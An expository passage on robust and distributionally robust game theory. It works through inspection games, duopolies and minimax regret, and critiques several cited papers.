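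Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, illustrates this with an asset worth either 1 or 2. The owner thinks the chance that it is worth 1 is 2/3, a buyer thinks it is 1/3, and their opinions are common knowledge. The asset's expected value is 4/3 to the owner and 5/3 to the buyer, so both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2. No common prior could produce these beliefs.

But a common prior can come very close. Suppose there are four equally likely cases. The asset is worth 1 in L1 and L2, and 2 in H1 and H2. If the true case is L1, the owner knows only that it is L1, L2 or H1, and the buyer knows only that it is L1, H1 or H2. The owner therefore thinks the chance that the asset is worth 1 is 2/3, and the buyer thinks it is 1/3, as before. But the owner can no longer be sure what the buyer thinks, because in L2 the buyer would know that the asset was worth 1.

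With more copies of each case, this doubt appears only at higher levels of reasoning about the other person's beliefs. Lipman proves that this method can match any finite number of levels in any finite model where the players agree about what is possible. A theorist who wants to model disagreement can therefore keep the common prior and give up common knowledge. This weakens the objection that a common prior cannot accommodate disagreement, but it also means observing a few levels of people's beliefs can do little to confirm that they share a prior.

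More basically, it is unclear what the prior describes, because the employee has always known their own cost and no lottery ever took place. Gul considers two interpretations in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. If the model only describes what players now believe about each other, the earlier stage and the assumption that players agreed then are both meaningless. If the earlier stage is real, Gul argues, the approach is no longer Bayesian, and a common prior is hard to justify.

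In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) respond to this kind of doubt by restating versions of the assumption without the imaginary stage. Lipman credits later work by them and by Yossi Feinberg with showing that a common prior is equivalent to the absence of common knowledge of disagreement. This clarifies what the assumption means for players' actual beliefs, but not why those beliefs should satisfy it.

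*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* stresses that some outcomes remain impossible even without a common prior. Players with different priors must still choose best responses. A shirking employee, for example, must still consider how likely an inspection is.

### Can robust players pass for Bayesians?

A robust player's strategy is often also optimal for some probabilities, namely the adversary's weights at the saddle point. One can then describe robust players as Bayesians with pessimistic beliefs, but there may be no common prior that produces those beliefs.

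No common prior that gives every type a positive probability can make the robust equilibrium with private costs a Bayesian equilibrium. The cost-12 employee is willing to randomize only if they are certain that the employer's cost is 4, and the cost-4 employer only if it is certain that the employee's cost is 12. The cost-8 employee is willing to work only if they put a probability of at least 2/3 on the employer's cost being 4. The prior would therefore have to give a positive probability to an employee cost of 8 together with an employer cost of 4, but then the cost-4 employer could not be certain that the employee's cost was 12.

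These beliefs don't meet the condition in Lipman's theorem, because when the costs are 8 and 4, the employer rules out an employee type that actually exists. Lipman's method of adding copies of the cases therefore cannot reproduce them.

The players' worst cases can be different payoff tables, which is also why their worst-case payoffs in a zero-sum game may not add up to zero. If Bayesian players have a common prior, their expected payoffs do add up to zero, because the payoffs in every table do and the players average over the tables with the same weights.

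*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) gives an example in which the payoffs are chances of winning and always add up to 1. An attacker approaches through either the hills or a valley, and a defender guards one route. The attacker wins by choosing the unguarded route, unless that route is the hills and a storm destroys the army there. Neither player can forecast the weather.

If the generals guard against the worst case, the attacker fears a storm and the defender fears calm weather. The defender's only equilibrium strategy is to guard the valley. An attacker who fears a storm then expects to lose on either route, so he is willing to go through the hills with any probability. The defender will stay in the valley as long as this probability is at most 1/2. If it is exactly 1/2, the defender can count on a 1/2 chance of winning and the attacker on none, so their guarantees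 add up to only 1/2, even though one of them will win.

Konczer's own solution gives each general the weather probabilities that maximize expected regret, where regret is how far the general falls short of the best choice for the actual weather. The defender acts as if the probability of calm weather were 0.71, and the attacker as if it were 0.41. Their own estimates of their chances of winning add up to 0.88, and Konczer calls the 0.12 missing from 1 a "perceived price of uncertainty".

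No common prior reproduces Konczer's solution, in which the defender goes to the hills 29 percent of the time and the attacker goes to the valley 41 percent of the time. Under any common prior that gives both kinds of weather some probability, these two percentages would be equal.

### More equilibria or fewer

Replacing averages with worst cases can also change the number of equilibria. If the two traders choosing between ice cream and umbrellas agree that the chance of sun is 2/5, a trader who sells ice cream alone earns 1.6 on average, and each earns 0.8 if both sell it. The corresponding averages for umbrellas are 1.2 and 0.6.

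Each trader wants to sell what the other doesn't, so there are three equilibria. In two, the traders specialize in different goods, and in the third, each brings ice cream with probability 5/7. The robust game has only one equilibrium, in which each trader brings ice cream with probability 0.27. The traders no longer specialize because a trader who always brings the same good could earn nothing.

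The number of equilibria can also rise. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at a concert and no longer care which, but either the Bach or the Stravinsky concert will be cancelled. Each gets 1 if they meet at the concert that takes place, and 0 otherwise. If each concert is equally likely to be cancelled, there are three equilibria: both go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or each tosses a coin.

In the robust game, let p and q be the probabilities that Alice and Bob go to Bach. Alice expects pq if Stravinsky is cancelled and (1 − p)(1 − q) if Bach is. Her worst-case expected payoff is the smaller of these. As long as Bob randomizes, it is highest when the two are equal, which happens at p = 1 − q. Bob's best response to Alice gives the same condition, q = 1 − p. Every pair of probabilities that adds up to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. The three Bayesian equilibria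 are also robust equilibria. For example, when both always go to Bach, each has a worst-case expected payoff of 0, but neither can raise it alone.

The guarantees in these equilibria range from 0, if Alice and Bob always go to different concerts, to 1/4, if both toss a coin.

### When should a player with data use a prior?

Harsanyi suggested that one can often regard a player's subjective probabilities as estimates of long-run frequencies. A prior has a clear basis when the rival comes from a population the player has observed, but less basis when the rival is unlike any the player has met or the population has changed. For example, an employer who becomes known for lax inspections may attract more applicants who dislike working, so old records would understate the share of such applicants.

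The amount of data a player needs depends on the decision. Suppose employees follow their plans from the Bayesian equilibrium, and let f be the share of employees with a cost of 12. These employees shirk with probability 4/5, so an inspection saves 12f on average. An employer with an inspection cost of 4 should inspect if f is above 1/3.

If the employer knows that 50 of 100 earlier employees had a cost of 12, a 95 percent confidence interval for f runs from about 40 to 60 percent. Inspecting is the right choice throughout this range, so the employer doesn't need to know f exactly. With 5 out of 10, the interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent, which is too wide to show whether inspecting is the right choice.

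An employer with a cost of 6 should inspect if f is above 1/2, which is in the middle of both intervals. With the larger sample, however, the wrong choice costs at most about 1.2 per employee, because the two actions are almost equally good when f is close to 1/2. A prior is therefore most useful when the same action is best for every probability that fits the data, or when a mistake would cost little.

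It also matters who knows how common each type is. Suppose everyone follows the robust plans, and an employer with a cost of 4 privately learns that the two types of employee are equally common. The average probability of shirking is 2/15, so an inspection saves 2 on average and costs 4. The employer should stop inspecting, which raises its average profit from 0.73 to 2.33. If employees discovered that inspections had stopped, they would all shirk. If the even odds became common knowledge and everyone used them, play would move to the Bayesian equilibrium, where the same employer loses 1 on average.

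A player whose data rule out some probability distributions but leave many possible can guard against all the remaining ones. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) takes this approach and presents its model as a generalization of Nash's, Harsanyi's, and Aghassi and Bertsimas's.

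## How does it differ from a distributionally robust equilibrium?

In a distributionally robust game, players don't know the odds of the possible payoffs, but they can rule some odds out. Each player has an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions that it regards as possible. It chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in that set. If F is the ambiguity set, player i solves

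max over x of [ min over Q in F of E_Q u(x, x₋ᵢ) ],

where E_Q is the average over utility functions u drawn from Q. In a distributionally robust equilibrium, every player does this.

In the earlier example, the ice cream seller gains 3 by opening in the sun and loses 1 by opening in the rain, and the reverse is true for the umbrella seller. In the robust equilibrium, both stay at home. Suppose they now learn that the chance of sun, w, is between 30 and 70 percent. The ice cream seller then expects 4w − 1 from opening, and the umbrella seller expects 3 − 4w. Both figures are at least 0.2, so both open.

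### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Some ambiguity sets contain every distribution with certain moments, which are averages such as the mean or the mean squared deviation. For example, an employer may know only that an inspection costs between 4 and 6, and 5 on average.

Other sets contain every distribution within some statistical distance of a reference distribution, usually the frequencies in past data. If half of the recorded days were sunny, a seller might consider any chance of sun within 10 percentage points of one half. Under a common measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the set includes only distributions whose values all occur in the reference distribution. If every recorded inspection cost 4 or 5, the set contains no distribution in which some inspections cost 6.

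Optimal transport instead measures how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose half of the recorded inspections cost 4 and half cost 5. Moving 10 percent of the probability from 5 to 6 takes a transport budget of 0.1. With that budget, the employer considers some distributions in which inspections can cost 6, but none in which they cost more than 4.6 on average.

### Why only the averages matter

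If players care only about expected payoffs and have no private information, a finite distributionally robust game is just a robust game with a different uncertainty set. A player's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the entries in its payoff table, and the players' strategies determine the weights. Since nobody has private information, the weights are the same whichever table is the true one. The player can therefore average the tables first and apply the weights afterwards:

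E_Q[u(x, x₋ᵢ)] = ū_Q(x, x₋ᵢ),

where ū_Q is the table of mean payoffs under Q. Let M be the set of mean tables that the distributions in F produce. The lowest expected payoff over F is then the lowest payoff over M, whatever strategies the players use. The distributional game therefore has the same equilibria as the robust game with uncertainty set M.

Loizou (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players*, uses this linearity to recover three familiar models:

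- If every distribution in F has the same mean table, the game is an ordinary game with that table.
- If F contains only one distribution, the game is a Bayesian game without private information.
- If F contains every distribution on an uncertainty set U, the game is the robust game over U, since adding averages of the tables in U doesn't change the worst case.

Between these extremes, the ambiguity set determines how cautious the players are. If neither player in the inspection game knows any costs, but both know that the employee's cost averages between 9 and 11 and the employer's between 4.5 and 5.5, they plan for costs of 11 and 5.5. The employee then shirks with probability 0.37 and the employer inspects with probability 0.73. Both probabilities lie between those for known averages of 10 and 5 (0.33 and 0.67) and those of the robust game (0.4 and 0.8).

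The reduction also shows when an equilibrium exists. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) uses the set of mean tables to give a short proof of Qu and colleagues' 2017 theorem that a distributionally robust equilibrium exists in any finite game if the possible mean payoffs are bounded. Individual payoffs can be unbounded, as long as extreme ones are rare enough.

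### When the average cost or demand is not enough

The reduction uses mean payoffs, which may differ from the payoffs at the mean of an underlying quantity, such as the number of customers. Suppose a trader has 10 umbrellas and expects between 0 and 20 customers, with an average of 10. If exactly 10 customers come every day, the trader sells 10 umbrellas. If 0 or 20 come with equal probability, the trader sells only 5 on average. No distribution with the same average gives lower sales, because the trader always sells to at least half of the customers. The trader should therefore plan for average sales of 5.

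Private information causes a more basic problem because rivals' actions then depend on their payoffs. If employees' costs average 10, every employee may have a cost of 10, or half may have a cost of 8 and half a cost of 12. These groups may shirk at different rates, so an employer needs to consider whole distributions of types.

For example, take the inspection game in which everyone knows only their own cost. Suppose past data show that between 40 and 60 percent of employees have a cost of 12 rather than 8, and between 40 and 60 percent of employers have a cost of 4 rather than 6. In equilibrium, the cost-12 employee shirks with probability 2/3 and the cost-8 employee works. The cost-4 employer always inspects, and the cost-6 employer inspects half the time.

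We can check this from what each side fears. An employee fears that 60 percent of employers are the stricter type, and so expects an inspection with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which leaves the cost-12 employee indifferent between working and shirking. An employer fears that 60 percent of employees have the higher cost, and so expects 0.6 × 2/3 = 40 percent of employees to shirk, which leaves the cost-6 employer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The cost-12 employee would shirk with probability 4/5 if everyone knew that the types were equally common, and with probability 4/15 if nobody had any information about how common they were.

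### Players who dislike risk

A player who dislikes risk cares about both the average payoff and how much payoffs vary. Loizou's players, also described in the earlier thesis *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, use conditional value at risk, which is the average payoff over the worst share ε of cases. At ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε falls, it covers only the worse cases. The players average over everyone's randomization first, so they apply the measure only to the uncertainty about the payoff table.

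In Loizou's model, players know limits on the payoffs, the mean payoff table, and a bound s on the average distance from that mean. The ambiguity set contains every payoff distribution that fits this information. Each player chooses the strategy with the best conditional value at risk under the worst distribution in the set.

For example, an employer's inspection cost might lie between 4 and 6 and average 5, with nothing else uncertain. With ε = 1, the employer plans for a cost of 5. With ε = 3/4, the worst distribution has a cost of 4 in a quarter of cases and 5⅓ in the rest, so the employer plans for 5⅓. With ε = 1/2, the worst distribution has a cost of 4 in half of cases and 6 in the other half, so the employer plans for 6, as in the robust game. The employee's probability of shirking rises from 0.33 to 0.36 and then to 0.4. If the cost could differ from 5 by at most 0.3 on average, an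 employer with ε = 1/2 would plan for only 5.3.

Loizou proves that the game reduces to an ordinary one if all players are risk-neutral, if s is zero, or if only one payoff table is possible. Otherwise, the equilibria solve a system of multilinear equations and inequalities, like the one Aghassi and Bertsimas derived for robust games.

However, Loizou's numerical results for the inspection game are wrong. In one reported equilibrium, the employee always shirks and the employer never inspects, although an inspection would cost at most 6 and save a wage of 15. In another test, both players consider only the worst 5 percent of cases. The ambiguity set is wide enough for all these cases to involve the worst possible payoffs, so the game is equivalent to the robust one. Its only equilibrium has probabilities of 2/5 and 4/5, but none of the five profiles Loizou lists matches it.

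### Risk aversion as a larger ambiguity set

Conditional value at risk is itself a worst-case average. It is the lowest average payoff a player can get when the probabilities of the cases may change, but none may rise above 1/ε times its original value. Risk aversion of this kind therefore has the same effect as a larger ambiguity set.

Gangwani and Sinha apply the same idea to all coherent risk measures. In terms of payoffs, a measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

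- A mix of two uncertain payoffs is worth at least the same mix of their values.
- A payoff that is at least as high in every case is worth at least as much.
- Adding a sure amount raises the value by that amount.
- Multiplying the payoff by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.

Andrzej Ruszczyński and Alexander Shapiro proved in 2006 that, under mild technical conditions, any such measure equals the lowest average over some set of distributions. Because expected payoffs are linear, it follows that a finite game with such players and no private information is still a robust game over a set of mean tables, and risk aversion changes only which tables the set contains.

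Gangwani and Sinha's players have a sample of payoff tables instead of a known distribution. One measure the paper studies, mean-semideviation, is the mean payoff minus γ times the average shortfall below it. In the first example, two players each choose between two actions. Both get 1 if their actions match in state A or differ in state B, and 0 otherwise.

If state A occurs in 60 percent of the data, players who match get 0.6 on average. Their average shortfall is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so matching is worth 0.6 − 0.24γ. A player who tosses a coin instead expects 0.5 in either state. Matching for certain is therefore an equilibrium at γ = 0.2 but not at γ = 0.8. The remaining equilibria are those in which at least one player randomizes evenly.

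The second experiment uses a variant of the prisoner's dilemma with three possible payoff tables. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while cooperating yields 3 with probability 3/4. Gangwani and Sinha drew five tables, computed an equilibrium, and tested it on 10,000 further draws. They repeated this 100 times. As risk aversion increased, the players' average payoffs tended to rise, though not steadily, and their worst payoffs fell.

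The true frequencies help explain this. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of risk aversion and gives each player an average payoff of 0.75. Once γ exceeds about 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates 78 percent of the time and gets 1.84. The benefit of risk aversion can therefore depend on which equilibrium the solver finds.

Risk aversion can also lower a player's average payoff. In a third game, only the row player faces uncertainty. As it puts more weight on its worst cases, its own equilibrium strategy doesn't change, but the column player's does. At the highest level of risk aversion, the variance of the row player's payoff has fallen by more than half, but its average payoff has also fallen, from 1/2 to 1/6.

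### Computing distributionally robust equilibria

For the measures that Gangwani and Sinha study, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as it is in ordinary games. In practice, their exact formulation stopped producing solutions as they increased the numbers of actions and samples. They also tested a gradient method on two-player games with 50 actions per player and 500 to 4,000 sampled tables. In fewer than half of these games, it found a profile from which no player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating.

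*Distributionally Robust Nash Equilibria via Variational Inequalities* (Alizadeh, Farsi and Jalilzadeh, 2025) develops a gradient method for games in which players choose from a continuous range and minimize costs. Each player has an adversary, who assigns probabilities to a list of scenarios. At each step, the players adjust their choices to lower their expected costs, and the adversaries move probability towards the costlier scenarios. If a step leaves the permitted range, the algorithm moves to the nearest permitted point. To save time, it uses a random sample of the scenarios at each step.

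A variational inequality expresses the goal as a single condition. At a solution, no small permitted change helps any player or adversary. Alizadeh and colleagues assume that an equilibrium exists, that the sets of choices and probabilities are convex and compact, and that each cost is convex in the player's own choice. Under these assumptions and a monotonicity condition like Rosen's, they prove that the average of the first T steps has an expected error of order log T/√T. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes more than a hundred times as many steps.

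The proof has a gap because it requires monotonicity in the players' choices and the adversaries' probabilities together, but the stated assumption covers only the players' choices. The joint condition can fail if a rival's choice affects a player's cost differently across scenarios.

This happens in their own experiment, which has five players with ten decisions each and 100 scenarios. The algorithm still converged, but the theorem does not explain why. The experiment also allows any probabilities over the scenarios, so each adversary can put all the weight on the worst one. The game is therefore an ordinary robust game with 100 possible cost functions for each player.

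### Ambiguity about what rivals will do

Players can also know every payoff but be unsure how their rivals will act. Economists began to study this case in the 1990s, using Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's decision theory, in which a person has a set of beliefs and maximizes the lowest expected payoff across them. The main question is how closely the beliefs have to match what rivals actually do.

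Peter Klibanoff proposed in 1996 that a player's set of beliefs need only include the rivals' true strategies. In the free-rider game, both players receive 1 if anyone contributes. Suppose contributing costs 0.4. If each player fears that the other might do anything, both contribute, since this guarantees each of them 0.6. This is an equilibrium by Klibanoff's definition, because the set of all strategies includes what the other player really does.

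Kin Chung Lo's stricter definition, also from 1996, requires every strategy that a player considers possible to be a best response to the rival's own beliefs. Mutual contribution based on unlimited fear does not meet this requirement, because a rival with the same fear would never choose not to contribute.

Massimo Marinacci's model, published in 2000, represents ambiguity with probabilities that can add up to less than 1. A player might assign 0.5 to the rival contributing and 0.3 to the rival not contributing. The missing 0.2 measures the ambiguity, and a cautious player adds it to the worse outcome.

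### Strategically robust equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues limit the players' fears by distance. Let B_ε(x₋ᵢ) contain every distribution over the rivals' actions within an optimal-transport distance ε of their equilibrium strategies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy solves

max over x of [ min over σ in B_ε(x₋ᵢ) of u(x, σ) ].

At ε = 0, a distributionally robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough to include every distribution, each player uses a security strategy, which has the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the rivals do. Unlike Mass's rational maximin criterion, the definition does not require a feared action to be rational for the rival.

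The choice of distance matters. In the example of the car and the family at the kerb, a Kullback–Leibler set around the strategy of always waiting would exclude the possibility that the family steps out. Sets based on finitely many moments may not shrink to a single distribution, so they may not give Nash equilibria as a special case.

Lanzetti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every ε if there are finitely many players and actions, or if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The feared set changes gradually with the rivals' strategies, so it doesn't make the jumps that can prevent an equilibrium when players fear every rational reply. If the action sets are also convex and each player's payoff is concave in its own action, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

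In a strategically robust game with two players, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem, as in an ordinary game, because the adversary replaces the rival's strategy. In Gangwani and Sinha's problems, the adversary's weights multiply both players' strategies, so the problems are not linear even with two players.

For the car and the family, ε is the largest probability with which the other side might depart from its expected behaviour. The equilibrium in which the car keeps its speed and the family waits disappears at ε = 0.03. Between 0.11 and 0.65, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits. From 0.66, the car stops and the family still waits, so neither moves.

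### Why caution can raise everyone's payoff

In several of their examples, Lanzetti and colleagues find that strategic robustness raises every player's payoff, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". In the mixed Nash equilibrium of the free-rider game, each player contributes with probability 0.6. A player who fears that the rival's probability of contributing could be ε lower than expected is willing to randomize only if the expected probability is 0.6 + ε. At ε = 0.2, both contribute 80 percent of the time and each gets an average payoff of 0.64, up from 0.6 in the Nash equilibrium. At ε = 0.4, both always contribute and the average payoff is back to 0.6.

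The inspection game behaves similarly. At first, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. Each probability falls by ε as they become more cautious, and both players gain. Uncertainty about their own costs has the opposite effect, making them shirk and inspect more.

Lanzetti and colleagues show that, in the Cournot duopoly, guarding against ε extra units from the rival is like having a higher unit cost. It therefore has the same effect as guarding against uncertainty about one's own cost. When both firms have a known cost of 18, each makes 34 units and earns 1,156. If each guards against 18 extra units, each makes 28 and earns 1,288, and customers pay 64 per unit instead of 52. The firms also make 28 units each when neither knows its cost and both plan for a cost of 36.

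A firm does not gain by being the only cautious one. If its rival knows it is cautious but is not cautious itself, the cautious firm makes 22 units and earns 880, while the rival makes 40 units and earns 1,600.

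## What does worst-case play cost, and is it too cautious?

A player who guards against the worst case gives up some payoff whenever the worst case doesn't happen. This loss is small if the uncertainty is small.

### A bound on the loss

Let u⁰ be the nominal utility function. Suppose it belongs to U, and that no utility function in U differs from it by more than d for any combination of strategies. Let x be a robust equilibrium and y any other strategy for player i. Then

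u⁰(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ ρᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) ≥ u⁰(y, x₋ᵢ) − d.

The first inequality holds because a worst-case payoff is never above the nominal one, the second because xᵢ is a worst-case best response, and the third because the worst case is at most d below the nominal payoff. So no player could gain more than d by switching in the nominal game, which makes the profile a d-Nash equilibrium. If the true utility function is another one in U, no player could gain more than 2d, because that function differs from the worst case by at most 2d.

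A player can lose almost this much. Suppose a trader can go to a market that pays 3, give or take 1, or take a job that pays 2.01 for certain. The trader takes the job because the market might pay only 2, and so gives up 0.99 if the market pays 3, or 1.99 if it pays 4.

The loss is often much smaller. Crespi, Radi and Rocca first linked robust equilibria to approximate ones in 2017. A later paper by Crespi and colleagues gives an exact figure, the opportunity cost of uncertainty, which is the best nominal payoff a player could get against the rivals' equilibrium strategies minus the nominal payoff of the player's robust strategy. A robust equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game exactly when ε is at least the largest of the players' opportunity costs. This follows almost directly from the definitions.

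In the Cournot duopoly where neither firm knows any costs and the level of uncertainty is δ, each firm makes 34 − 6δ units. If a firm's cost is really 18, its best reply to that output is 34 + 3δ units, so it makes 9δ units too few and loses (9δ)², or 81δ², in profit. At full uncertainty (δ = 1), it earns 1,288 instead of 1,369. The 2017 paper's bound on this loss grows in proportion to δ, and for a firm that can make up to 60 units it is 1,080δ. At δ = 0.1, the bound is 108 but the true loss is only 0.81, because the profit curve is nearly flat around its peak.

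At full uncertainty, each firm would pay up to 81 to learn that its cost is 18, if its rival kept making 28 units. But if both firms learned their costs, they would return to the nominal equilibrium, where each earns 132 less than under full uncertainty.

### Can any behaviour be a robust equilibrium?

Crespi and colleagues also prove a converse. For every approximate equilibrium of a nominal game, some uncertainty set makes it a robust equilibrium.

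In a finite game, two possible payoff tables per player are enough to make the player's current strategy a best response in the worst case. The first is the nominal table. The second subtracts from all of each action's payoffs the amount by which that action would out-earn the current strategy in the nominal table, given what the rivals do (a negative amount if it would earn less). In the second table, every strategy then earns the same against these rivals as the current strategy earns in the nominal table. If the player thinks either table is possible, the current strategy guarantees this amount, and switching cannot guarantee more.

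The construction works for any ε, however large. Since every profile in a finite game is an ε-Nash equilibrium for a large enough ε, every profile is a robust equilibrium for some uncertainty set. For example, suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if they cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Mutual cooperation is a robust equilibrium if each player suspects they might get only 3 by defecting.

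Crespi and colleagues see the converse as a new reason to take approximate equilibria seriously. Economists usually explain a player's failure to gain the last ε of payoff by the cost of searching for a better strategy, but caution could also explain it. They add that a particular uncertainty set is usually consistent with only some of the approximate equilibria, so it can help to choose among them. This works only if there is evidence about the set that is independent of the players' behaviour, because an analyst who chose the set after seeing that behaviour could explain any outcome.

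Limiting what can be uncertain lets the theory rule out some outcomes again. If the duopolists are unsure only of their costs, and 18 is among the possible values, each plans for a cost of at least 18. Their outputs must then satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 102 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 102. Both firms could make 25 units, but not 40, because fear of high costs never leads a firm to produce more.

### When does shared caution raise profits?

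If both firms have a cost of 18 per unit and each makes q units, each earns q(102 − 2q). A cartel would choose 25.5 units each, which maximizes this profit. In the nominal equilibrium each firm makes 34, because neither accounts for the profit its extra units take from the other. Caution reduces output, which moves both firms towards the cartel's choice.

Caution raises the firms' profits only up to a point. Firms that plan for a cost of c produce (120 − c)/3 units each. Each firm's profit rises until c reaches 43.5, then falls, dropping below the nominal 1,156 once c exceeds 69.

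In the duopoly that Crespi and colleagues study, the firms are unsure about demand instead. Firm 1 earns

x₁(102 − bx₁ − rx₂),

where b measures how much the firm's own output reduces its profit per unit, and r how much its rival's output does. Suppose both are nominally 1, as before, but the true pair could lie anywhere on the line from (b, r) = (0.6, 2) to (1.4, 0). Either the rival's output matters a great deal and the firm's own output matters little, or the reverse. At a level of uncertainty δ, the line shrinks towards the nominal point.

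| Level of uncertainty δ | Output of each firm in the symmetric equilibrium | Profit if b = r = 1 | Guaranteed profit | Outputs in the asymmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 1,156 | 1,156 | None |
| 0.5 | 32.9 | 1,191 | 866 | None |
| 0.75 | 32.4 | 1,206 | 734 | 17.7 and 44.2 |
| 1 | 31.9 | 1,219 | 610 | 16.5 and 41.1 |

Although the two firms are identical, at high uncertainty there are two equilibria in which one produces 2.5 times as much as the other. With this uncertainty set, a firm's worst case is a high r unless it produces more than 2.5 times as much as its rival, in which case its worst case is a high b.

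At δ = 1, a firm whose rival makes 41.1 units plans for a worst case of r = 2 and makes only 16.5. The larger firm faces little competition, so it expands until it is 2.5 times as large as its rival. Beyond that point, its worst case would be b = 1.4, and further expansion would lower its guaranteed profit. If b and r are actually 1, the larger firm earns 1,827 and the smaller one 731, so caution helps only the larger firm.

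The asymmetric equilibria appear when r can exceed 2b, which happens here once δ passes 0.56. (Crespi and colleagues' printed formula for this threshold gives one minus the correct value.) The condition on r is demanding. In their model, a rival's output never affects a firm's price more than the firm's own output does, so r can exceed 2b only if the firm's marginal cost falls steeply as it produces more.

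Shared caution can also lower both firms' profits. If the line runs from (0.6, 1.6) to (1.4, 0.4) instead, firms in the symmetric equilibrium plan for b = 0.6 and r = 1.6. The low b raises their output by more than the high r reduces it, so each makes 36.4 units. If b and r are both 1, each firm earns 1,062, compared with 1,156 in the nominal equilibrium.

### Lost performance in communication networks

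Parsaeefard and colleagues measured how much utility users lose by being cautious when they divide their transmission power between channels. In an example with two users and weak interference, total utility fell from 1.6 in the nominal equilibrium to 0.585 in the robust one.

This apparent loss of 63 percent is the gap between a nominal payoff and a guarantee, because Parsaeefard and colleagues define utility in the robust equilibrium as its worst-case value. The same comparison for the duopoly with unknown costs would show profits falling from 1,156 to 784, even though firms with a cost of 18 would earn 1,288.

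The theory also limits how far the users' strategies can move. If the game is strongly monotone, the distance between the nominal and robust equilibria is at most the size of the uncertainty divided by a constant. The constant measures how quickly the users' marginal utilities change as their strategies change. In the example, the limit was 1.31 and the strategies moved by 0.72.

In one example with strong interference and several nominal equilibria, total utility rose slightly, from 3.018 to 3.077. Parsaeefard and colleagues attribute such gains to users interfering less with each other. But the effect was irregular when they averaged over 100 sets of channels. The robust equilibrium did better than the nominal one at 10 percent uncertainty and much worse at 20 percent, and it did better at 50 percent than at 40 or 60. The researchers propose an algorithm to exploit the gains, in which users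 who detect that there may be several equilibria act as if they were uncertain and widen their uncertainty sets as long as their utilities rise.

In return for any loss, the users get steadier performance. In a simulation with three users and 16 channels, the users planned for errors of 50 percent. When the system's parameters varied by 50 to 150 percent, total utility fluctuated widely in the nominal equilibrium but stayed stable in the robust one. The benefit was smaller in a network of queues. With uncertainty of 70 percent, total delay rose by up to 2 percent without robust planning and by about 1.4 percent with it.

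### Is the worst case arbitrary?

Critics object that worst-case reasoning depends too much on how large an uncertainty set the analyst chooses. In the duopoly with unknown costs, each firm makes 28 units if the highest possible cost is 36. If the analyst raises that limit to 45, each makes 25, even if a cost above 36 would occur only once in a century.

Possibilities inside the edge of the uncertainty set don't affect how a player behaves. A firm that knows its cost is between 35 and 36 behaves like one that knows only that its cost is between 0 and 36. Crespi and colleagues point out that two uncertainty sets with the same "worst-case frontier" always produce the same equilibria. They treat this as a convenience, because a player needs to know only the frontier, but it also means that players ignore most of what they know.

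In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, Renou and Schlag (2008) object that worst-case players focus on the wrong cases. In a version of their example, option A yields 0, 10 or 4.5, depending on the state of the world, and option B yields 0.1, 1 or 5. A worst-case player chooses B because its lowest payoff is 0.1 rather than 0, even though A yields 9 more in the second state.

One reply to the concern that worst-case play is too cautious is to adjust the level of uncertainty, δ. Crespi and colleagues interpret δ as a measure of how little confidence a player has in the nominal payoffs, so a less fearful player has a lower δ. But someone still has to choose δ, and small differences can matter. In the duopoly with uncertain demand, the only equilibrium at δ = 0.55 is one where each firm produces 32.8 units. At δ = 0.56, there are also equilibria where one firm produces about 19 units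 and the other about 47.

Another reply is to fit the set to data. Suppose each firm has 36 monthly cost figures with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 9. Profit is linear in cost, so a firm that cares about average profit needs to know only its average cost. A 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from about 15 to 21. Firms that plan for 21 produce 33 units each. With 144 months of data, they would plan for 19.5 and produce 33.5. The edge of the set now depends on the data and moves inwards as more data accumulate. The confidence level is still a choice, but with 36 months of data, a level of 99 percent would raise the planned cost only to about 22. This approach assumes that future costs will resemble past ones, and a player without records cannot use it.

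### Minimizing regret instead

A player can also keep the uncertainty set but change the criterion. The regret of a strategy is the difference between what it earns and what the player could have earned by knowing the true utility function:

R(x, u) = max over y of u(y, x₋ᵢ) − u(x, x₋ᵢ).

A player who follows the minimax-regret rule chooses the strategy whose largest regret over U is smallest.

The single trader who chooses between ice cream and umbrellas would bring ice cream more often to minimize the largest expected regret than to maximize the worst-case payoff. Ice cream pays 4 in the sun and umbrellas pay 2 in the rain. If the trader brings ice cream with probability p, the expected regret is 4(1 − p) in the sun and 2p in the rain. The largest expected regret is lowest at p = 2/3, while the worst-case payoff is highest at p = 1/3.

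| Criterion | Probability of ice cream | Expected payoff in the sun | Expected payoff in the rain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case payoff | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Smallest largest regret | 2/3 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The regretful trader evens out missed opportunities, rather than payoffs as the worst-case trader does, and therefore favours the good that pays more. The regretful trader earns more on average than the worst-case trader if the chance of sun is above 1/3.

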